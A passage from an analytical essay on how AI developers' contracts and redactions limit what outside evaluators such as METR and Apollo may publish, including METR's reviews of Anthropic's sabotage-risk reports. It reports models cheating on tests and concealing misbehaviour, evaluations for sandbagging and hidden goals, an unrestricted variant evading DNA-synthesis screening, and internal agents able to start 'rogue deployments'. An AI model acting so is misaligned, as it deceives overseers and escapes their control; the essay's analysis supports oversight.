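These publications are evidence against the idea that OpenAI suppresses all bad news about employment, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claims. Richmond's report is about the near term and says that its categories are not forecasts of job losses. One of the projects said to have been dropped, by contrast, was on long-run forecasting. The report's foreword also directs readers to OpenAI's policy proposals, so the report would satisfy a rule that problems must come with solutions. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), the web page that presents the report, is labelled "Global Affairs".

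It is also unclear whether any of the five projects produced results. Saunders thinks the reporting suggests that OpenAI had produced long-run forecasts and kept them private, but "killed or sidelined" could equally describe a project that ended before anyone analysed the data. Every research group drops projects, but dropping one because of its findings is much worse. The evidence makes it plausible that OpenAI's political interests influence what its economists publish, but it doesn't establish that the company withheld finished results.

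### A result that METR did not expect

METR, where Cunningham now works, had an awkward result of its own in 2025. It ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Both the developers and outside experts expected the tools to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

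METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down was in some tension with its earlier finding that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Many of its researchers also believed that AI was advancing quickly and that the world was unprepared. In its notes on how it presented the result, METR says it considered titling the main chart something like "Developers Overestimate Speedup", a claim that had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. But METR was confident in its measurement and decided that the softer title would understate the slowdown. It also recognised that its own views might be wrong, in which case playing down a result that didn't fit them would mislead people. It therefore stated the slowdown in the title and put as much context as it could in the chart, because many people would see nothing else.

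This is METR's account of its own conduct. The decision was easier for METR than it would have been for an AI company, because METR is a non-profit with no AI product to sell, and a surprising result brings it attention. But METR published its reasoning, so readers can judge the decision.

The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. METR began a second experiment that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

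METR called these results unreliable because developers had been selective about whether to take part and which tasks to do. Some refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. The developers' choices, made before METR had anything to publish, mostly removed tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the published estimates probably understate the benefit.

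METR released both datasets, which let outsiders explore how much the missing tasks might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used assumptions chosen to favour large benefits and arrived at a 20% speedup, which its author did not offer as a best guess. In May, METR (2026) published a survey whose respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

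### Registration, full reporting and deadlines

Medicine has had the same problem. Drug companies left failed trials unpublished for decades, so the published trials made treatments look better than they were. Researchers now register many trials in advance, stating what they will measure. In the United States, a 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results, generally within a year of collecting the final data on the main outcome. Saunders notes that compliance is still partial.

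Machine-learning researchers have tried advance registration on a small scale. At a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, they submitted their plans for review before running their experiments. For a frontier model, the plan could name the benchmark, the harness, the number of variants and attempts, and the rule for choosing which score to publish. METR's trial used a limited form of advance registration by requiring developers to specify each task before they learned whether they could use AI. This let METR see that some developers were abandoning tasks assigned to be done without AI, though it could not see tasks they never submitted.

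AI developers could get around registration in a similar way, by running a benchmark privately and registering the test only after they get a result they like. This is easier for them than for a drug company, because a benchmark can take just a weekend, while a trial on hundreds of patients is hard to keep secret. Registration would therefore work best when someone other than the developer holds the test and records every attempt.

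LMArena is in that position, and Singh and colleagues asked it to publish every variant's score permanently. They also proposed a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time per provider. LMArena has adopted neither proposal. The limit would still leave an expected excess of 0.85 standard errors for three equally good variants, so it would reduce the bias from 27 variants by a little more than half. Publishing every score would do more, but companies would object that it revealed unreleased products. A compromise would be to publish just the winning score and the number of variants tested. The number would reveal very little about a product, and readers could use it to estimate the excess with a table like the one above. Developers could still test variants elsewhere first, for example on ArenaHard, which is public and whose results have a 98.6% correlation with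 Arena rankings.

The same researchers came close to proposing a deadline when they suggested that LMArena could disclose each quarter which models it had tested in the previous quarter. Three months suits AI much better than medicine's one-year deadline, because after a year a newer model would often have replaced the one in the results.

A deadline for publishing results would do little about projects like the one OpenAI reportedly dropped, because a study that stops early has no results to publish. A public register of studies would help more, since outsiders could see that a project had started and ask what happened to it. For this to work, companies would have to register each study before they knew whether the results would be favorable.

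## What may an outside evaluator publish, and who can stop it?

An outside evaluator has less reason than a developer to withhold an unwelcome result, but it may not be free to publish one. Evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they test an unreleased model, and its terms determine which findings they can make public. Few of these agreements are public, but OpenAI has published parts of its own that show what an evaluator could do under them.

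### OpenAI's contract terms

In a November 2025 post about external testing, OpenAI included three excerpts, which it called "illustrative", from more than one of its agreements with outside testers. Two use the term "Supplier" for the tester, and the third uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". Any one evaluator's contract may contain only some of this wording.

Under the excerpt on research publications, either the evaluator "retains" the right to use its "work product" or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, "as applicable". The work product presumably includes the evaluator's results and draft reports. So some evaluators apparently own what they produce, while others transfer ownership to OpenAI and receive permission to use it.

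Both groups may use the work only for non-commercial purposes such as research and teaching. They may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without the company's prior written consent. They must submit the work to OpenAI and get its written approval before they publish it or disclose it to anyone.

The last condition gives OpenAI the right to approve the whole text, including passages with nothing confidential in them. The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and lists no acceptable grounds for refusal. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI explains that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A court might hold the company to that explanation, but a ruling would come too late for an evaluator who wants to publish on launch day.

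Whether a result is confidential depends partly on timing. OpenAI's confidential information includes its "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work the evaluator produced using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the proposed publication date, so some findings stop being confidential if the evaluator waits for the release. However, the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model, so results from an early version stay confidential after OpenAI releases a later one.

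It isn't always obvious which version of a model an evaluator has tested. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on 4 November 2025 and another version on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the newer version was final. A day later it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR's published report includes a few results from the early version, which OpenAI must have approved.

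A second excerpt defines confidential information more broadly, to include whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology while doing the work, all of the evaluator's work product, and the terms of the agreement. Read literally, this makes an evaluator's results confidential even if they concern a model that anyone can use. The definition excludes information that the evaluator already had, that it obtained legitimately from somebody else, or that became public through no fault of the evaluator.

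The remaining excerpt lists exceptions. Confidentiality ends two years after a party discloses the information, but a trade secret stays confidential for as long as it remains one. Researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. They may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

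Under this two-year term, anything OpenAI told METR in confidence about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would stay confidential until November 2027, at least a year after OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2. The time limit also may not help an evaluator publish its own results, because it runs from when one party discloses information to the other, and the evaluator generated those results itself.

### A worked example

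Suppose OpenAI is the developer in the earlier hypothetical hacking test. In the evaluator's tests, the final model finds the flag in 58% of runs, and a version with its safeguards removed finds it in 75%. The evaluator also reads the final model's raw chain of thought, where the model often decides that a step is too dangerous and gives up. OpenAI explains in confidence how it trained the model to refuse. The evaluator concludes that the model is a much better hacker than the 58% suggests, and that anyone who gets around its safeguards will benefit from that ability. OpenAI then releases the final model to the public.

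| Finding | Excerpt on research publications | Excerpt defining confidential information | Excerpt listing exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model scores 58% | No longer confidential, but OpenAI must approve the text | Confidential, as the evaluator's work product | Free to publish in non-commercial research |
| Version without safeguards scores 75% | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential for at least two years |
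| Quotations from the raw chain of thought | Unclear, and OpenAI must approve the text | Confidential | Unclear |
| OpenAI's account of its refusal training | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret |
| Conclusion that 58% understates the model's ability | Confidential where it depends on the private evidence | Confidential | Confidential where it depends on the private evidence |

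The excerpts differ most on when an evaluator could publish the 58% score. An evaluator whose contract contained the exceptions could publish it as soon as the model was on sale. One whose contract contained only the approval clause would have to ask OpenAI first, and under the broad definition of confidential information the score would remain secret until OpenAI agreed or published it. If OpenAI put the score in its system card, the evaluator could repeat it, but OpenAI would have chosen which of the evaluator's results became public.

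The quotations are harder to classify. They arguably stopped being outputs of a non-public model when OpenAI released it. But if customers can't see the raw chain of thought, OpenAI could reply that it has never made this form of the model generally available. In practice, the company has allowed short quotations, such as the two passages of the model's reasoning in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

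After the launch, the evaluator could also buy ordinary access, repeat the test and publish the new score as a customer. That would avoid most of the contract's restrictions, but the report would come out weeks later and would lack the evidence from the chain of thought and the version without safeguards. Readers would see the reassuring 58% without the reasons for thinking it too low, which could mislead them more than if nothing were published.

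OpenAI has let evaluators publish results from model versions that it never released. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both a launch candidate and a "railfree" variant. SecureBio tested whether the models could get past DNA synthesis screening, the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. The railfree variant did better than any model SecureBio had tested before and found a way to evade certain screening systems, though the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor. If SecureBio's contract resembles the excerpts, SecureBio needed and received OpenAI's consent to publish that finding.

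### METR's terms from 2023 to 2026

METR had far less freedom when it started. In 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR's founder, Barnes, corrected a common belief that these tests had been audits, explaining that METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no "right or responsibility" to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence a release. METR also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never had access to the version that OpenAI launched.

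METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to warn anyone else if it found something alarming. The lack of responsibility mattered as much as the lack of a right, because it meant the public could infer nothing from METR's silence.

In August 2025 METR published its own report on GPT-5, with a note on how independent the work had been. When a reader asked about redactions, Lucas Sato of METR replied that it had removed details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

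Redactions can make a conclusion harder to check even when they don't change it. The checklist contained questions for OpenAI about facts that METR couldn't establish by testing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measurements were not misleading, so the answers were part of the evidence. Readers of the GPT-5 report couldn't see all of that evidence.

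METR found a partial solution three months later. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a table summarising OpenAI's assurances, for example that training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR warns that it has not verified these statements. In one entry, however, METR discloses only that OpenAI "shared confidential information" about METR's assumptions, so readers cannot check what OpenAI said. METR relied on those assumptions to forecast that over the next six months OpenAI's models would stay below a time horizon of 20 hours, a level it considered too low for the catastrophes it was assessing.

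In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model to evaluate, along with a railfree version, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to some of METR's questions about risk. METR's report opens with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". METR says the informal understanding was that the review was for confidentiality, and that it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block us from sharing conclusions" that depended on private information, so it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

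OpenAI's legal right extended to some of the most important judgements in the report. METR's own test gave very different results depending on how METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and on scores from OpenAI on other benchmarks to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. METR was also reassured by OpenAI's record of catching misbehaviour, which it knew about partly from incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share. OpenAI could have objected to METR publishing either judgement insofar as the evidence was still private.

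The published report gives some reason to believe METR's claim that OpenAI didn't interfere, because parts of it are unflattering. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and wrote that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. A company using its approval right to protect its image would probably have tried to soften those passages. Still, METR's notes can only describe reports that were published. If OpenAI had blocked a report completely, its broad definition of confidentiality might have prevented the evaluator from mentioning the report at all.

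METR came under more pressure after the Hugging Face breach that summer, which it investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and maintained that, apart from these edits, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, so OpenAI could influence the report without needing a contractual veto.

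### Other developers and evaluators

METR's work with Anthropic is less well documented. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 22 September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a "partnership". METR uses the same label for its evaluations of OpenAI's models, so the label shows that the developer took part but not what the developer could remove. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Anthropic named METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model.

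In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR received an unredacted draft of an internal review and unredacted samples from alignment tests, but it was "currently unable to publish" Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist (METR, 2025). That summer, METR had also been unable to publish OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.

In November 2026 METR published a report on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. METR still published its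 main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

A developer's formal power therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will remove. OpenAI could have refused consent to METR's conclusions in June, but by METR's account it allowed all of them. In November, Anthropic used a right to redact to remove most of the best evidence. This doesn't show that one company is more open than the other, because the two reports drew on different material, and internal data about the pace of research is probably more sensitive than most test results.

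Developers' terms also depend on how long they have known the evaluator. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models operate. Anthropic has a point that newcomers are more likely to disclose something by accident. But new firms also have the most to gain from pleasing the company, because once they earn its trust they no longer need its approval to publish.

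Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026. Weeks before, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports and said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. That practice is much narrower than the approval clause OpenAI had published 11 months earlier.

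Google's contracts with evaluators do not seem to be public, and METR's list of model evaluations includes no Google model. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) outlines practices among its members. The report recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", which leaves each company to set its own terms. Google did take part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, under freer terms than in an ordinary model evaluation.

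The most detailed terms since OpenAI's 2025 excerpts come from Apollo Research. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or analyse AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

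According to Apollo's statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. It can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

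These terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 approval clause. They limit the reasons for which OpenAI can remove material and let Apollo tell readers how much the removal mattered. In the worked example, an evaluator with these terms could at least warn readers that the 58% was probably too low and that OpenAI had removed the evidence for this.

The other three evaluators have different terms. thezvi writes that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, and OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR had proposed.

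OpenAI also controls much of what the evaluators can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and that it chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. It also often approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. An evaluator that is free to publish everything it finds may still miss a problem because it never saw the relevant records.

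### Should a developer be able to refuse consent?

Much of the case for confidentiality comes from METR itself. It values developers being able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading, and thinks it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. Without such protection, developers would show evaluators less. OpenAI let METR read the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, which allowed METR to look for signs of deliberate underperformance. A report based on good private evidence may well be more useful than one based only on public evidence.

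Developers also fear that an evaluator's staff will carry secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring the evaluators from working at two labs at once.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the heavy redactions in METR's November report on different grounds. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would damage the company commercially and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

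McCandlish's argument is plausible, and a critic who wants AI development to slow down should take it seriously. But Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and the deletions that keep a dangerous roadmap from competitors also protect Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Developers should also have the chance to check a report's accuracy before it comes out and to explain why they think anything in it is mistaken. Outside evaluators work quickly with unfamiliar systems, and OpenAI's warning about the bug in November 2025 may have saved METR from publishing wrong numbers.

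All of these are good reasons to let a developer see a draft, dispute the facts and remove particular secrets, but they don't justify letting it block the whole report. A developer could protect a training method by deleting the paragraph that describes it, and could respond to an error by publishing a reply. An approval right mainly adds the power to block a conclusion that contains no secret, or to delay it until people have lost interest.

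A right to redact will still cause arguments because, as one of Reuters' sources said, the information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Details of how a company trained a model to refuse requests could help a competitor, but they might also be the best evidence of whether the model will keep refusing them. A contract can't remove this conflict, but it can allow the evaluator to tell readers that it arose.

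### Payment and future access

Evaluators also have reasons outside their contracts to hold back. OpenAI's payments to outside testers, whether in cash or as subsidized use of its models, don't depend on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to please the company. But a firm that sells evaluations still wants more business from its main customers, a few large developers.

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it takes free access and tokens from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes its admission that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR has also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations have close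 personal relationships with such staff. Avoiding all such ties would be difficult in a field of a few dozen organisations.

Some commercial ties are much larger. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in the two companies' press releases about the evaluation. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. thezvi notes that *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

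Developers probably influence evaluators more through access than through money, since even a non-profit that refuses payment can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. For SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI agreed to five business days, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

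Employees who help evaluators may be taking a risk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration on safety. All three have criticised the November agreements. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching evaluators haggle over small improvements in access after OpenAI's chief executive had already promised them access like an employee's. Whether or not the firings were justified, OpenAI's remaining staff have a reason to be careful about what they tell Apollo.

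Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A contract could do part of this by guaranteeing an evaluator access to a developer's next few models, whatever it published about the current one. The November agreements are much shorter. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and OpenAI says it intends to follow it with a longer one in early 2027, with access to more models. Transluce will therefore have to decide how critical to make its first report at about the same time as OpenAI settles the terms of the second assessment.

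## Can an outside reviewer report on evidence the developer keeps private?

A developer that won't publish its evidence can still let an outside evaluator read it in private and tell the public whether it supports the developer's claims. Financial auditors do something similar with a company's books. Readers must rely on the evaluator's judgement instead of the evidence, so they need to know how much the evaluator saw, what it had to leave out, and who else influenced the report.

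METR has worked this way in reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in an assessment of four companies and, with Redwood Research, in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very low "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions will contribute to a later catastrophe. The announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the report as practice for obligations the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one internal and one by METR.

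METR received both the complete version of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report and the edited public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the deletions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the four questions METR considered: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the deletions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any deletion mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

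The deletions were fairly small. They covered details of how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each deletion where it occurred, so METR could assure readers that the rest of the text was intact. METR agreed that the deleted passages were commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and thought publishing them would have done little good or even some harm.

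Two pieces of deleted information affected METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (the computation that a fixed set of algorithms would need to match the model's performance) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, which helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this information, and the final report says that METR received it. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that an outsider found it useful, but they can't check it.

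METR could also ask follow-up questions, in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published one lists nine minor and three significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed some of the problems in the report and answered other points privately. The fixes improved the report, but the public never saw how good Anthropic's reasoning was before METR corrected it.

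METR dealt with this problem in its next review, which covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the version it received on 11 February and the revised version it received on 3 March, and told readers to rely on the first.

The March document, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), goes through five deletions. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but readers have only the stated reason to judge a deletion by, and only someone who has seen the passage can say whether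 that reason is accurate.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the report. Some of the answers persuaded METR to soften or drop a criticism. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR wanted more analysis of the cause, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained privately. Its review records this as an "issue resolved by private correspondence". Readers can see that METR had an objection, but they can't judge whether Anthropic's answer was convincing.

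Private evidence didn't always help Anthropic. The company had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably worse. METR was able to publish that this made it slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

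METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It would also have been less confident overall if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR gave its most critical verdict in May 2026, in a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as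 a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it completely.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, but by May 2026 it also had its own test results, and there had been no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. METR's approval therefore doesn't always mean that it accepts Anthropic's reasoning. In October 2025 it mostly accepted the reasoning as well as the conclusion, but in May 2026 it accepted the conclusion for its own reasons.

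The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report still relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and the staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. A report with no visible redactions isn't necessarily more open than one with five, because the developer may have summarised the private evidence instead of quoting it and then redacting it.

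thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic's plan to issue risk reports every three to six months and to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive, public external review. The current policy does not guarantee that each report will be reviewed in full, and so far METR has reviewed only parts of the February and August reports.

METR published the first of its August reviews, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, on 20 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, probably refers to this review in a heading that says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The second, again on automated research, appeared on 5 November. For it, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding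 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

That finding is probably the best argument for this kind of review. Readers could not have learned from the public report alone that the private evidence was more worrying, and METR was able to tell them even though it could not publish all its estimates.

### The study of Anthropic's research pace

On the same day, METR published its separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of the process. METR spent 11 weeks on the study, conducted about 15 interviews with key staff and submitted a full report of roughly 100 pages. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data.

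In return for Anthropic's right to redact, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, adds that METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR also included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

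METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is one of the study's most important conclusions, but it is also one of the hardest to check because, according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR says that it isn't confident in the conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't tell which information changed METR's view, or guess how another round might have changed it.

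Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". Both statements can be true, since Anthropic limited what METR could show rather than what it could conclude. But METR's independence is less useful to readers when they can't see its reasons, particularly as METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

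thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as the price of getting the report. He also supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could put the full text before people who have a duty to the public.

### Four companies in one report

In 2025, METR planned a Frontier Risk Report that no single company would control. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed assessing each company as a whole, at regular intervals, and combining the assessments into public reports on the industry. The first report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

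The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents in their own work. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which private facts about itself METR could publish. METR wrote the public report after those decisions, and the companies had no right to approve it.

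The order of these steps gave METR more freedom than the approval clauses in ordinary model tests do. A company could protect a particular secret, but it had to decide which facts to release before METR wrote its argument about the industry, so it had little opportunity to offer a fact in exchange for a milder conclusion.

METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication and described this as a courtesy and a notice rather than a request for approval. In response to their feedback, it made minor edits to correct errors or add information. The companies could therefore check the draft for accuracy, as developers reasonably ask to do, but didn't have time to prolong negotiations until METR gave in.

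METR made a much larger concession before the project started by agreeing that any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved some of its private information for publication. If six companies had joined and the two with the most alarming private reports had left, METR could have published a truthful report on the other four, and readers would not have known that the sample had become more reassuring. There is no evidence that any company left, but the agreement would have hidden a departure.

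Letting companies leave silently probably helped METR recruit them. A company is more likely to join an experiment if its withdrawal won't make the news, and without some such promise METR might have had no report to publish. That makes the term reasonable for a pilot. The missing results would be more of a problem if METR kept the term in later editions, when companies would have a better idea of what an assessment might find.

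METR's main finding was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments very hard to shut down. It reported this finding about the participating companies as a group, so no company had to answer for it alone.

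METR admits that its wish for good relations with the companies affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normal editing, and readers lose little by it. The public loses more when a reviewer avoids comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute grades the same companies using public documents and survey answers, while METR, which had seen private evidence from all four, chose not to compare them for readers.

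One reader who commented on METR's announcement thought these admissions might matter more than anything else in the report. In the reader's view, evaluation that depends on a company's goodwill is limited, because the evaluator has more to lose than the company if they fall out. In its defence, METR says that it stands by its claims and conclusions, that the companies gave it more access and editorial independence than in earlier projects, and that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

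The reader is largely right about bargaining power. METR doesn't need the companies' money, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it can't buy access to their internal models. Its reviews in May and November show that its published work doesn't always please the companies, which weakens the criticism. But the reviews can't show how often METR decided that a smaller point wasn't worth disputing.

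### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

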